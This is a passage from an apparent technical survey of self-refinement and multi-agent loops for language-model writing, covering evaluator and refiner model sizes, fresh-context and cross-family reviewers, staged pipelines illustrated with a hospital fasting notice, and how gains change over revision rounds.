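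*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that splitting one model into several agents changes nothing under certain conditions. A single agent must receive the same prompts in the same order, with the same visible history at each step. The random choices in generation must also match, and any tools must behave predictably. The single agent then produces the same transcripts with the same probabilities, because the same model continues the same text at every step. In experiments on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, but not essay or story writing, a single agent matched the multi-agent workflows with less computation, because it could reuse its processing of the text that the steps share.

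The equivalence fails once a developer hides part of the history from one of the agents. In *LLM Review* (2026), several agents write stories and review one another's first drafts. Each agent then revises its own story without seeing the others' revisions, which is meant to stop the stories from becoming alike.

### Does a fresh context help?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model finds more errors in a fresh session than in the conversation where it wrote the text. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten technical tutorials, ten presentation scripts and ten pieces of code, all in Korean. Each item contained five planted errors, such as a wrong date or a contradiction. The same model then reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of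 its findings that match a planted error.

| Review | Context | Tutorials | Scripts | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Full conversation | 22.3 | 22.1 | 37.0 | 27.1 |
| Second review, same session | Full conversation and first review | 19.2 | 14.0 | 31.9 | 21.7 |
| Fresh session with request | Original request and text | 17.4 | 19.9 | 34.1 | 23.8 |
| Fresh session, text only | Text | 24.5 | 20.7 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

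Among the comparisons with the text-only session, only its lead over a second review in the same session was statistically significant. Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance, since its score ranged from 23.7 to 37.2 across the three runs. The first version of the paper made stronger claims, but Song later excluded one same-session run after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. The comparison also has a language problem, because the fresh sessions reviewed in English and the others in Korean, while the matching program compared the findings with Korean descriptions.

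The weak second review is the most useful result for loops. An evaluator that sees its own previous review seems to add false alarms without finding more errors. Song describes Self-Refine as staying within a single session, but in Madaan and colleagues' equations the evaluator never receives its old comments, unlike the tutor in the tutor-student loop. The experiment ended with a list of faults, so it didn't test whether fresh reviews lead to better rewritten prose.

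### The tutor and the student

The tutor-student experiment does include revision, but of code. Özdemir and Oztop used one model with 7 billion parameters for both roles and gave it 100 programming problems. The student may output only code. The tutor lists the code's strengths and problems, gives instructions for fixing the problems, and then judges the code correct or wrong. The loop ends if the tutor judges it correct. Neither agent can run the tests that determine the final score, which is the average percentage of test cases passed. The change column compares each method's final answers with its first answers, and token counts are averages per problem.

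| Method | Tests passed (%) | Change from first answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, one round | 29.45 | −0.46 | 5,399 |
| Self-Refine, two rounds | 27.59 | −2.32 | 15,286 |
| Tutor-student, up to one round | 31.13 | +0.34 | 2,491 |
| Tutor-student, up to two rounds | 31.62 | +0.83 | 5,277 |
| Tutor-student, up to three rounds | 31.24 | +0.45 | 9,622 |

With two rounds, the tutor-student loop finishes 4.0 points ahead of Self-Refine and uses about a third of the tokens. Its first answers happened to be 0.9 points better, so revision accounts for about 3.2 points of the lead, mostly because Self-Refine makes its answers worse. The tutor-student loop improves its own answers only slightly, by less than the reported spread of about two points on each score.

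This result can't be attributed to having two agents, because the prompts, contexts, stopping rule and amount of computation also differed between the loops. Self-Refine had a separate solver, critic and refiner and always ran its full number of rounds, while the tutor could accept a first answer unchanged. If most of the damage comes from rewriting correct code, the stopping rule alone could explain much of the difference. How the code is labelled may also matter. The tutor receives it as a user message, and Tsui found that models correct errors in a user's message more readily than the same errors in their own reply.

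### Which role needs the largest model?

Yang and colleagues isolate the effect of model choice much better. They vary the size of the model in one role at a time and use the largest model in the other two. They do this within two families of open models, Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion). Each draft gets one round of revision.

Two of the five benchmarks involve prose. In one, the models summarise 500 CNN/DailyMail news articles and are scored on the percentage of the reference highlights that each summary covers. In the other, they use given keywords to write a sentence missing from the middle of each of 500 short stories, and GPT-4 rates how well it fits. The other three benchmarks are meeting schedules, logic puzzles and code optimisation.

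The table gives the difference between the best and worst scores as the model in each role changes size, first for Qwen3 and then for Gemma 3. The last column shows how much comments from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 evaluator improved the result compared with refining without comments. It has two figures because the researchers averaged the gain once across generator sizes and once across refiner sizes.

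| Task | Generator | Evaluator | Refiner | Gain from a 0.6B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 | 4.6, 5.2 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 3.7, 4.0 |
| Meeting schedules | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 | 9.7, 10.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 | 8.0, 7.9 |
| Code optimisation | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 | 9.0, 11.1 |

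On story sentences, the size of the evaluator hardly matters. Adding a tiny evaluator raises GPT-4's rating by about 4 points, but varying its size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters changes the rating by only 0.6 points. The evaluator is also the role least sensitive to size in every other row, for both model families. Its size can still matter, though. On Qwen3's news summaries, changing it moves the score by up to 8 points, close to the generator's 10. The refiner's size always matters most in Qwen3, but in Gemma 3 the generator's matters more on summaries, puzzles and code.

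A small refiner can make the text worse. With Qwen3-32B in the other two roles, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size produced text that scored below the first draft. This happened with the 0.6-billion-parameter refiner on all five tasks, and with the 1.7-billion-parameter one on story sentences. The gains in the last column are relative to rewriting without comments, so a weak refiner could benefit from comments and still produce text worse than the first draft.

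Yang and colleagues read 50 cases in which the smallest refiner had made a draft worse and the 32-billion-parameter one, working from the same comments, had not. In 41 of them, the comments were sound or at least harmless, but the small refiner changed parts that were already correct when applying them, whereas the large one made only the necessary edits. In the other nine, the comments were misleading, and the small refiner followed them while the large one kept the original text. A developer who wants to save money is therefore better off shrinking the evaluator first and being careful about shrinking the refiner.

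### Why doesn't a larger evaluator help more?

The small effect of evaluator size seems surprising because precise feedback greatly improved results in experiments such as RefineBench. Yang and colleagues suggest that, in their own experiment, the larger evaluator's comments may have contained little that the smaller one's lacked, or the refiner may have failed to use what they added.

Samples of the evaluators' comments were scored by hand from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a comment did not mislead. On logic puzzles, 70% of the comments from the 32-billion-parameter evaluator scored at least 3, compared with 64% from the 0.6-billion-parameter one. When the large evaluator was right, the small one was usually right or harmless, and the two tended to mislead on the same drafts. The large evaluator's main advantage was that it caught more errors. In one schedule, both noticed that a meeting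 was 15 minutes too short, but only the large one noticed that another meeting started before the person was free.

These scores mostly favour the explanation that the comments are similar. They leave some room for the other explanation, because the large evaluator caught extra errors but the revisions weren't much better. Hand-scoring the comments can't show how much of the advice the refiner followed, though.

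*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tests whether a larger evaluator improves revisions, using 1,000 writing tasks from WritingBench. Three Qwen3 writers revised their drafts with comments from an 8-billion-parameter evaluator and then from a 32-billion-parameter one. A model judge rated the quality of the comments and how fully the revisions carried them out, both on a ten-point scale. The larger evaluator's comments scored only 0.10 to 0.17 points higher. The writers followed them no better, with changes from −0.22 to +0.01, and the quality of the text rose by 0.02 to 0.09. Two Llama writers gained slightly more from a 70-billion-parameter evaluator, at 0.13 and 0.15.

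Enlarging the refiner had a much greater effect. Given the same drafts and comments, larger refiners scored 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on following the advice, and the text improved by a further 0.31 to 0.56. Both explanations therefore have some support for prose. Larger evaluators wrote slightly better comments, but the writers did not follow them more closely.

One pair of revisions shows how better advice can be harder to use. The task was to rework a martial-arts story around calligraphy. The 8-billion-parameter evaluator suggested a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger part, and the 8-billion-parameter writer made most of them. The 32-billion-parameter evaluator recommended making the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival, the climax, the ending and the dialogue work together. Its comments scored 9.00, compared with 8.33 for the smaller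 evaluator's, but the writer adopted only isolated pieces, and the score for following the advice fell from 8.75 to 3.50. The researchers chose this example because it fits the pattern, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

These results are compatible with RefineBench, where the feedback drew on marking criteria that the model had not been given. In the size experiments, large and small evaluators received only the task and the draft.

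Training can also make feedback more useful without making the critic larger. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) treats finding an error, describing it and correcting it as separate steps. An untrained refiner produced larger improvements when paired with a critic fine-tuned for the task than with an untrained critic.

### Critics trained for a particular writer

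When the evaluator is a separate model, a developer can train it without changing the writer. *RL4F* (2023) did this with GPT-3 as the writer and a critic several orders of magnitude smaller. This approach works with a model already in use, preserves its other abilities, and takes far less compute than training the large model. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) later rewarded critics based on the quality of the writer's revisions, on tasks that included summarisation and dialogue.

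A good revision doesn't prove that the criticism was good, because a capable writer may improve a draft while ignoring the comments. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* therefore bases the reward on the whole exchange. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the writer produces a revision from each. A judge model reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether everything stayed true to the task. It then gives a score $r_i$ from 1 to 10. Training makes a critique more likely if it beat the other three for the same draft, using

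$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_4)}$$

All four critiques are of the same draft and go to the same writer, so the comparison favours advice that this particular writer can carry out.

The researchers then tested the critics in a single round of revision, before training the writer. The writer was always Qwen3-8B, and its first drafts scored 72.33 on WritingBench.

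| Feedback given to the writer | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's comments on a different text | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained critic, 120 billion parameters | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for good comments alone | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded for good revisions alone | 74.44 | +2.11 |
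| 8B critic rewarded for the whole exchange | 75.11 | +2.78 |

This is among the clearest evidence for prose that specific feedback matters. General advice did no better than telling the writer to revise without comments, and comments meant for another text did worse. The untrained critic, 15 times the size of the trained ones, improved on uncommented revision by only half a point, while the trained critic improved on it by 1.8 points. Even the larger gain is modest on a 100-point scale, and the scores came from an automatic evaluator.

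The researchers also trained the writer on pairs in which a judge preferred the revision to the draft. This raised the score of the writer's own answers to 75.96, or to 76.72 when training alternated between the critic and the writer for three rounds. Critics trained for other writers also helped, though less. Qwen3-8B scored 74.62 after training on revisions guided by a critic made for Llama-3.2-3B, and 75.08 with a critic made for Qwen3-4B.

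Three students also compared the trained and original writers' answers to 50 assignments without knowing which writer had produced them. The majority preferred the trained writer's answer on 42 assignments and the original writer's on three. But the trained writer's parameters had changed, so this comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer the text that comes out of the loop itself.

### A critic from another model family

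A model from another developer might have different blind spots. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 30 Korean texts and programs that Claude had written. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of about 32, compared with 28.6 for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not statistically significant. Flash was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

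The averages don't show how much scores differed on the tutorials, where the other developers' models scored between 30.1 and 42.1, depending on the model and whether it received the original request, while Claude scored between 17.4 and 24.5 under its four conditions. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest. Even Flash outscored Claude on the tutorials, so reviewer strength is unlikely to fully explain the difference. However, there were only ten tutorials, Song didn't test this difference for significance, and the matching program may have undercounted the findings in Claude's English reviews.

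Two reviews from different model families also found more errors than two from the same family. In the first run, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors against 82 among the 145 where a comparison was possible, so the mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. All these comparisons held the number of calls equal, but not the computation used.

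Reviewers from another model family also make their own mistakes. About 9% of their false alarms appeared to come from gaps in their knowledge, and in most of those the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. In a loop, the refiner might then delete a true statement. The percentage is rough because Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not check the categories by hand.

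In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also studied the revision step, using summaries of interviews, meetings and dialogues. They measured faithfulness (whether the source supports the summary) and varied the number of agents separately from the choice of model. At finding unsupported sentences, two copies of GPT-4o or two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet discussing the answer did no better than the best single model. Pairing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, by 1.6 points on interviews and 2.5 on meetings.

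That advantage mostly disappeared when a single model from another family acted as the evaluator. In the table, GPT-4o always rewrites the text. The scores come from MiniCheck, an automatic measure of faithfulness.

| Who finds and describes the errors | Interviews | Meetings | Dialogues | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original text) | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
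| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Both models, in discussion, with two copies of GPT-4o rewriting | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |

Replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the evaluator changed the scores by at most 0.8 points, lowering them on two datasets and raising them on two. This is the most direct test of a critic from another model family on prose, and it found almost no effect. However, the summaries used to develop the method came from five existing systems, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether an outside critic helps when GPT-4o would otherwise be judging its own text.

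The full arrangement in the last row scored highest everywhere, but it changes the number of agents, the mix of models and the amount of computation at once. The agents can discuss each step for up to ten rounds. The full arrangement beat GPT-4o alone by 0.8 to 3.2 points on the three summary datasets, but Wan and colleagues did not find this lead statistically significant on this measure.

Evaluators also differ in how strictly they score. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents scored 117 research papers that agents had written. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average. Codex gave every author the lowest scores, and Kimi Code gave every author the highest. These differences in strictness affected the scores more than any tendency of the agents to favour their own papers. If a loop stops when a draft reaches a fixed score, replacing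 a lenient evaluator with a strict one could add several rounds even when both find the same faults.

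## What does dividing the task into specialised stages add?

Most loops with a separate evaluator and refiner use one call to judge the whole text against every criterion and another to act on all the comments. A developer can also divide the task itself, separately from dividing the roles. The tutor-student loop, for example, uses different agents for writing and criticism, but both work on the whole programming problem.

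Some results that seem to favour specialised stages actually concern the separation of drafting, critique and revision. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024) compared separate prompts for these three roles with a single prompt that asked for all three. On summaries, the separate prompts won 77 of 100 comparisons. But the single prompt often produced weaker first drafts, perhaps because it already mentioned a later revision, so part of the advantage may come from a weakened baseline.

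### Three ways to divide the work

Dividing the task by criterion gives each quality of the text its own evaluator. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) does this in a program that rewrites abusive sentences politely. One critic estimates how toxic the rewrite still is and lists the offending phrases, another judges whether the meaning is preserved, and a third judges fluency. Three differently prompted writers produce the rewrites, and the critics' input doesn't identify which writer produced each one.

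A pipeline divided by operation uses a detector to find a fault, a critic to explain it and a refiner to fix it. Self-Refine's evaluator finds and explains faults in one call.

A developer can also divide the task by part of the text, moving from a plan to sections to the whole. For a scholarly digest, *Prompt Chaining in Practice* (2026) groups the material by theme, summarises each group and assembles the summaries. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer chain for meetings. It extracts facts from the transcript, scores their relevance from 1 to 10, arranges the most important ones in an outline, and expands the outline into a summary using only the extracted facts. About 40% of the facts remain after scoring.

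On two sets of meetings, this chain scored 1 for invented content, on a five-point scale where lower is better, while competing systems scored 3 or 4. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the division into stages contributed. The stage that checked the extracted facts against the transcript needed to correct only about 5% of cases.

### The patient notice in stages

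The hospital notice can use all three kinds of division. The pipeline below is an invented example in which code counts the words and a model call does each of the other jobs.

| Stage | Input | Output | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect facts | Patient leaflets, list of six required items | One fact per item, with the sentence that supports it | None; "not found" if the leaflets lack an item |
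| Write | Request, rubric, fact list | Complete notice | Any wording, but no medical advice from outside the fact list |
| Check facts | Fact list, notice | Each wrong phrase and the fact it contradicts | None |
| Check completeness | List of six items, notice | Each missing item | None |
| Check wording | Notice | Each difficult word and a plain substitute | None |
| Count words | Notice | Number of words over the limit | None |
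| Plan edits | Notice, fact list, four reports, priority rule | One list of edits | May reject a requested edit or plan a cut to make room |
| Revise | Notice, fact list, list of edits | Complete notice | Only the edits on the list |

Published prompts set similar limits. In *LongSumEval* (2026), a revision prompt for factual consistency lists questions with their correct answers. The model must fix inaccurate statements, keep the summary's structure, and add or remove only what consistency requires.

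The critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) returns a score out of 100 and at most 1,000 words of comments, and leaves all rewriting to another agent. The program also withholds the source documents from the critic. This works for judging argument or structure, but a critic without the leaflet would have to catch the coffee error from memory. The reviewer in *CoWriter* (2026) can look up source material to verify a claim. It reads the document and the writing goal, but not the conversation that produced them.

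Suppose the writing stage returns this draft of 124 words:

> Please follow these steps to prepare for your fasting glucose test, which measures the sugar in your blood, so that we can get a clear result. We know that going without food for several hours is not always easy. Do not eat anything for 8 hours before your test. On the morning of the test, drink only water, not tea or coffee, even black. Do not chew gum or smoke. Keep taking your usual medicines unless your doctor tells you to change them. If you did not follow these steps exactly, tell the phlebotomist when you arrive. Please ask our team if you have any questions.

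The facts are right. The completeness evaluator reports that the advice on diabetes is missing, and adding "If you have diabetes, speak to your doctor before you fast" would add 11 words. The wording evaluator suggests replacing "phlebotomist" with "person who takes your blood", which would add four more. The word count shows that the notice must lose at least five words to get under 120, but both changes would bring it to 139.

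Without further guidance, a refiner might delete the sentence about gum to make room, and the completeness evaluator would then flag it as missing in the next round. The priority rule prevents this by putting correct facts first, then the six items, then length, then wording. The refiner may shorten the notice only by deleting text that carries none of the six items. The planning stage therefore accepts both additions and removes the sentence about going without food (13 words) and the thanks at the end (10 words). The revised notice has 116 words. If it were still too long after all the optional text was removed, the pipeline would keep the advice and tell a member of staff that the notice exceeds the limit.

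### Why not just add up the scores?

Wang uses a priority rule too, but with numbers. Let $T$ be the toxicity of a rewrite, $S$ how well it preserves the meaning and $F$ its fluency, all between 0 and 1. The program first discards every rewrite with $S$ below 0.72 or $F$ below 0.70. It then ranks the rest by

$$U = 0.55(1 - T) + 0.30\,S + 0.15\,F$$

The thresholds matter because a weighted sum lets a strong score on one criterion make up for a very poor score on another. Suppose one rewrite is polite and fluent but changes the subject, with $T = 0$, $S = 0.2$ and $F = 1$, for a total of 0.76. Another keeps the meaning but is still somewhat rude, with $T = 0.4$ and $S = F = 0.9$, for a total of 0.735. The sum alone would select the first rewrite, but the thresholds eliminate it.

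In the test, choosing among the three writers' rewrites gave a combined quality score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best writer alone. The gain may not come from the priority rule, because choosing from several candidates can raise quality under many selection rules. Wang didn't compare the thresholds with a plain weighted sum, or the three critics with a single critic. The test also used only one small model, 100 sentences and simple automatic measures, such as a list of offensive words.

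Thresholds can also be too lenient. The final reviewer in Kirstein and colleagues' pipeline triggers a revision if a summary has more than three factual errors, more than two gaps in coverage or more than four errors in total, among other limits. A summary with three factual errors and no other problems would pass, which may be tolerable for meeting notes but not for medical instructions.

### Criteria that take turns

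A pipeline that has a separate evaluator for each criterion can also make a separate revision for each. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries, using faithfulness to the source, completeness and conciseness as the criteria. All the pipelines used the same 8-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o scored the results.

| Revision | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
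|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| One criterion after another, new session each time | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| One criterion after another, same conversation | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
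| All three at once, trained model | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |

Revising for completeness alone raised the completeness score to 62.0. When a separate revision for conciseness followed, the score ended at 51.5, so the second revision probably deleted much of what the first had added. Order also mattered in a further test with better feedback, where completeness reached 63.2 when its revision came last but 55.3 when the conciseness revision came last. Giving the refiner all the comments together reduced this gap to 1.5 points or less.

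A single pass with all three kinds of comment, using an untrained model, also had a higher average than either sequence. Asking for completeness alone did slightly better than asking for all three, presumably because these summaries had so much room to become more complete. The best result came from a model that Yun and colleagues trained on about 7,700 examples of weighing conflicting comments and rejecting mistaken ones, so we can't attribute its lead to the arrangement of the stages.

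The same evaluation method, run by different models, produced both the loop's feedback and the final scores, so the scores mainly measure progress on the loop's own criteria. The results still suggest fairly clearly that splitting the evaluation may help, but that it is better to combine the comments before revising. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) gives some support for this from longer texts. When research agents received feedback on more points at once, they still acted on most of it and damaged less of the content that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

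### Detect, critique, refine

The best evidence on dividing the task by operation comes from work on factual faithfulness. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa and colleagues split a summary into sentences and use MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, to compare each one with the source document. If every sentence passes, the summary is left unchanged. For each sentence that fails, a critic model quotes the wrong phrase, explains the error and suggests a correction. A refiner model then receives all these comments together, with instructions to change as little as possible.

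The researchers also ran the pipeline with stages missing. The table gives the percentage of interview summaries that GPT-4 rated as more faithful after revision. About 57% of the summaries had no errors before revision, so even an ideal pipeline could not have improved many more than 43%.

| Stages | Llama 2, 7B (fine-tuned) | Llama 3, 8B (fine-tuned) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 1 | 11 | 13 |
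| Detect, refine | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Critique, refine | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Detect, critique, refine | 13 | 17 | 21 |

The small models did best with all three stages. For GPT-4, critique and refinement were enough, and adding the detector didn't raise the percentage.

Comparing the critics' output with errors that people had found helps to explain this. Without a detector, the fine-tuned Llama critics output "no error" for 99% of the sentences in which people had found one, partly because they had been trained on a mixture of right and wrong sentences. With the detector, their comments matched the human-identified error 58% of the time. GPT-4 found the same error as people in 76% of cases without the detector but only 61% with it, because it never received the sentences that the detector, MiniCheck, had missed.

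Refinement worked better when the critic explained the error as well as locating it. When a fine-tuned critic only pointed to the wrong phrase, an ordinary Llama 3 refiner improved 13% of interview summaries. When the critic also gave a reason and a suggested correction, the refiner improved 16%. On a second set of summaries, the figures were 8% and 18%. The refiners mostly followed the comments. In 50 hand-checked revisions for each model, GPT-4 followed 92% of the comments, the fine-tuned Llama 3 refiner 96% and the Llama 2 refiner 69%.

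Wan and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as the refiner and scored the results with MiniCheck.

| Stages | Interviews | Meetings | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Refine | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Detect (by Claude 3.5 Sonnet), refine | 77.4 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Critique, refine | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Detect, critique, refine | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |

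Asking GPT-4o to improve faithfulness without giving it any comments lowered the meeting summaries' scores by 5.2 points. A detector prevented most of this drop, but only a critique raised scores on all three datasets. Adding a detector to the critique raised them by another 0.3 to 1.5 points.

Separating the critique from the detection also helped. The detectors' explanations of their own verdicts matched the human-identified error in at most 57.0% of cases, and a separate critique call raised the best figure to 69.5%. Most of the remaining mismatches came from detection. GPT-4o's critiques matched in 67.1% of cases when they relied on the models' detection, and in 95.1% when Wan and colleagues gave it the sentences that people had marked as wrong.

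For a strong model, then, the critique is the most useful stage to add. A detector is more useful when the critic is weak or the refiner tends to rewrite text that is already right.

### Letting a program choose the stages

In the pipelines so far, people decided where to divide the task. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines*, have a program search for the division. Their method, Workflow-Designing Agents, starts with one short prompt that asks a model to solve the problem. At each step of the search, the program picks one of three operations at random:

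- Replace rewrites one of the prompts.
- Add puts a new stage at the end.
- Split turns one long prompt into two consecutive stages.

Each stage receives the original question and the previous stage's output. For Replace and Add, the model receives three training examples, with its own attempts and the correct answers, and proposes new instructions. The new pipeline must do better on those three examples before the program tests it on a larger calibration set. For Split, the model receives only the prompt to be divided, and the best proposal goes on to calibration even if it did no better on the three examples.

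The program discards a pipeline if another does at least as well on every calibration example and better on at least one. A pipeline with a lower average can survive if it solves problems that the others miss. At the end, the program takes the pipeline with the highest calibration average and traces its ancestors. If an earlier version did just as well, the program returns that version instead, to remove late changes that brought no benefit. The chosen stages then stay fixed for every test question.

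Zhou and Cheng tested the method on five benchmarks with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and GPT-4.1-mini. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Initial solver | Self-Refine | Search without Split | Search with Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Qwen | 53.00 | 54.33 | 53.00 | 56.00 |
| LiveBench Math, Qwen | 57.38 | 65.57 | 67.21 | 68.85 |
| IFBench (precise instructions), Qwen | 38.67 | 47.67 | 42.33 | 47.67 |
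| BBEH (hard reasoning), Qwen | 23.33 | 25.67 | 29.33 | 31.67 |
| HotpotQA (questions across documents), Qwen | 40.67 | 39.00 | 51.33 | 52.00 |
| Average, Qwen | 42.61 | 46.45 | 48.64 | 51.24 |
| Average, GPT-4.1-mini | 43.38 | 44.60 | 45.31 | 49.00 |

The search with Split has the highest average for both models, but most of these tasks don't test prose writing. IFBench comes closest, because it tests whether a response follows exact instructions on things like format and word count. The search tied with Self-Refine on IFBench, at 47.67% for Qwen and 42.33% for GPT-4.1-mini. More than half of its average lead over Self-Refine on Qwen came from HotpotQA, where Self-Refine scored below the initial solver.

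The pipelines with Split made two calls per question on Qwen and three on GPT-4.1-mini. Without Split, they averaged 2.2 on both models. Self-Refine made up to seven, counting the first answer. Zhou and Cheng caution that they didn't match compute budgets, so the results don't rank the methods at equal compute. The new method used fewer calls to answer test questions, but on Qwen it had first taken 10 to 20 search steps to learn from examples with known answers, which Self-Refine didn't have.

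Comparing the search with and without Split comes closer to isolating the effect of dividing the task, but the number of calls again differs. On Qwen, the two largest gains from Split, 5.34 points on IFBench and 3.00 on SuperGPQA, came where the pipeline made two calls with Split and only one without it. On the other three benchmarks, the pipeline with Split made two calls instead of three and still gained 0.67 to 2.34 points. These gains are encouraging because extra calls can't explain them, but the smallest amounts to only about two questions, since each benchmark has at most 300 test questions.

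The prompts the program found for IFBench on Qwen closely resemble the planning and revision stages of the patient notice. The first has the model list every constraint, look for conflicts and set priorities without answering the question. The second has it write the answer. But the learned rule puts exact format first, then numerical limits, then fidelity to the content. If the model applied that rule to the patient notice, it could drop the advice on diabetes to stay under 120 words. That order makes sense for a benchmark that rewards verifiable constraints, so a developer who lets a program learn the priorities needs to check what the score rewards.

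The learned stages can also be too narrow. SuperGPQA covers many disciplines, but the first Qwen prompt has the model sort questions into management, education history and physical sciences. Those categories seem to come from the training examples.

### The costs of more stages

Each later stage depends on the earlier ones. If the first stage of the notice pipeline misreads the leaflet and records "water or black coffee", the writer will recommend coffee and the facts evaluator will approve it. If the writer happens to get the rule right, the evaluator will mark it as an error. Yun and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem by replacing good feedback with feedback from a smaller model. When the untrained refiner received all three kinds of comment at once, faithfulness fell from 83.3 to 80.1 and completeness from 60.0 to 56.0. A later stage can catch such errors only if it has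 the original source, so giving the facts evaluator the leaflet as well as the fact list would be safer.

Stages also lose context when they pass on less than they received. A fact taken from a meeting, such as "she approved the budget", means little without the sentence that named her. Kirstein and colleagues therefore store each claim with the minimum background needed to understand it. In the notice pipeline, the wording evaluator receives neither the leaflet nor the fact list, so it could suggest a simpler word with a different medical meaning, and the planning stage has to catch that error.

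Contradictory edits can make a loop repeatedly undo its own progress. In one of Wang's examples, a rewrite's toxicity rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second. A later version of the program lets only the most cautious writer make repairs and gives it the exact phrases to fix. It accepts the result only if the meaning and fluency still pass and either the toxicity has fallen or fewer offending phrases remain.

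Dividing the task also adds model calls and maintenance. One round of the notice pipeline takes seven model calls and a word counter, while one round of Self-Refine takes three calls. Wang's later version needs about 12 requests to rewrite one sentence. Some of the calls can use small models, although *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* suggests keeping the refiner large. The prompts also have to be consistent. If the hospital shortened the limit to 100 words, a developer would have to change both the writer's rubric and the word counter, or the writer would keep producing notices that the next stage rejects.

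## Do the gains continue after the first rounds?

In most published experiments, the first one to three rounds of criticism and revision bring nearly all of the improvement, and then scores level off or fall. Most of these scores are automatic, so readers may not prefer the later drafts even when scores keep rising. Each extra round takes at least two more model calls, and more in a pipeline with several evaluators.

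### Scores by round

Madaan and colleagues published scores by round for three of Self-Refine's seven tasks, averaged over GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained generation | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Code optimisation | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |

In constrained generation, successive rounds added 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points, each gain about half the one before. Huang and colleagues found that the first prompt for this task had not clearly asked for all the words, so the gains partly reflect how long the loop took to make up for that. Code optimisation gained 5.0 of its 6.8 points in the first round.

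Sentiment reversal gained only 2.9 points in all, spread fairly evenly over the three rounds. Its starting score of 33.9 doesn't match the main results, where plain answers averaged only 8.0 on this task. The other two rows do start from the average score of the plain answers in the main results, so the 33.9 probably comes from a different kind of comparison.

In *GIER*, Dewri (2025) ran a similar loop for five rounds, with 100 examples for each of three tasks. The prompts describe possible flaws in general terms instead of giving worked examples. In each round, GPT-4.1 scores its latest answer from 0 to 10 on every flaw, explains the scores, plans its changes and revises. Its context includes all the earlier analyses and answers.

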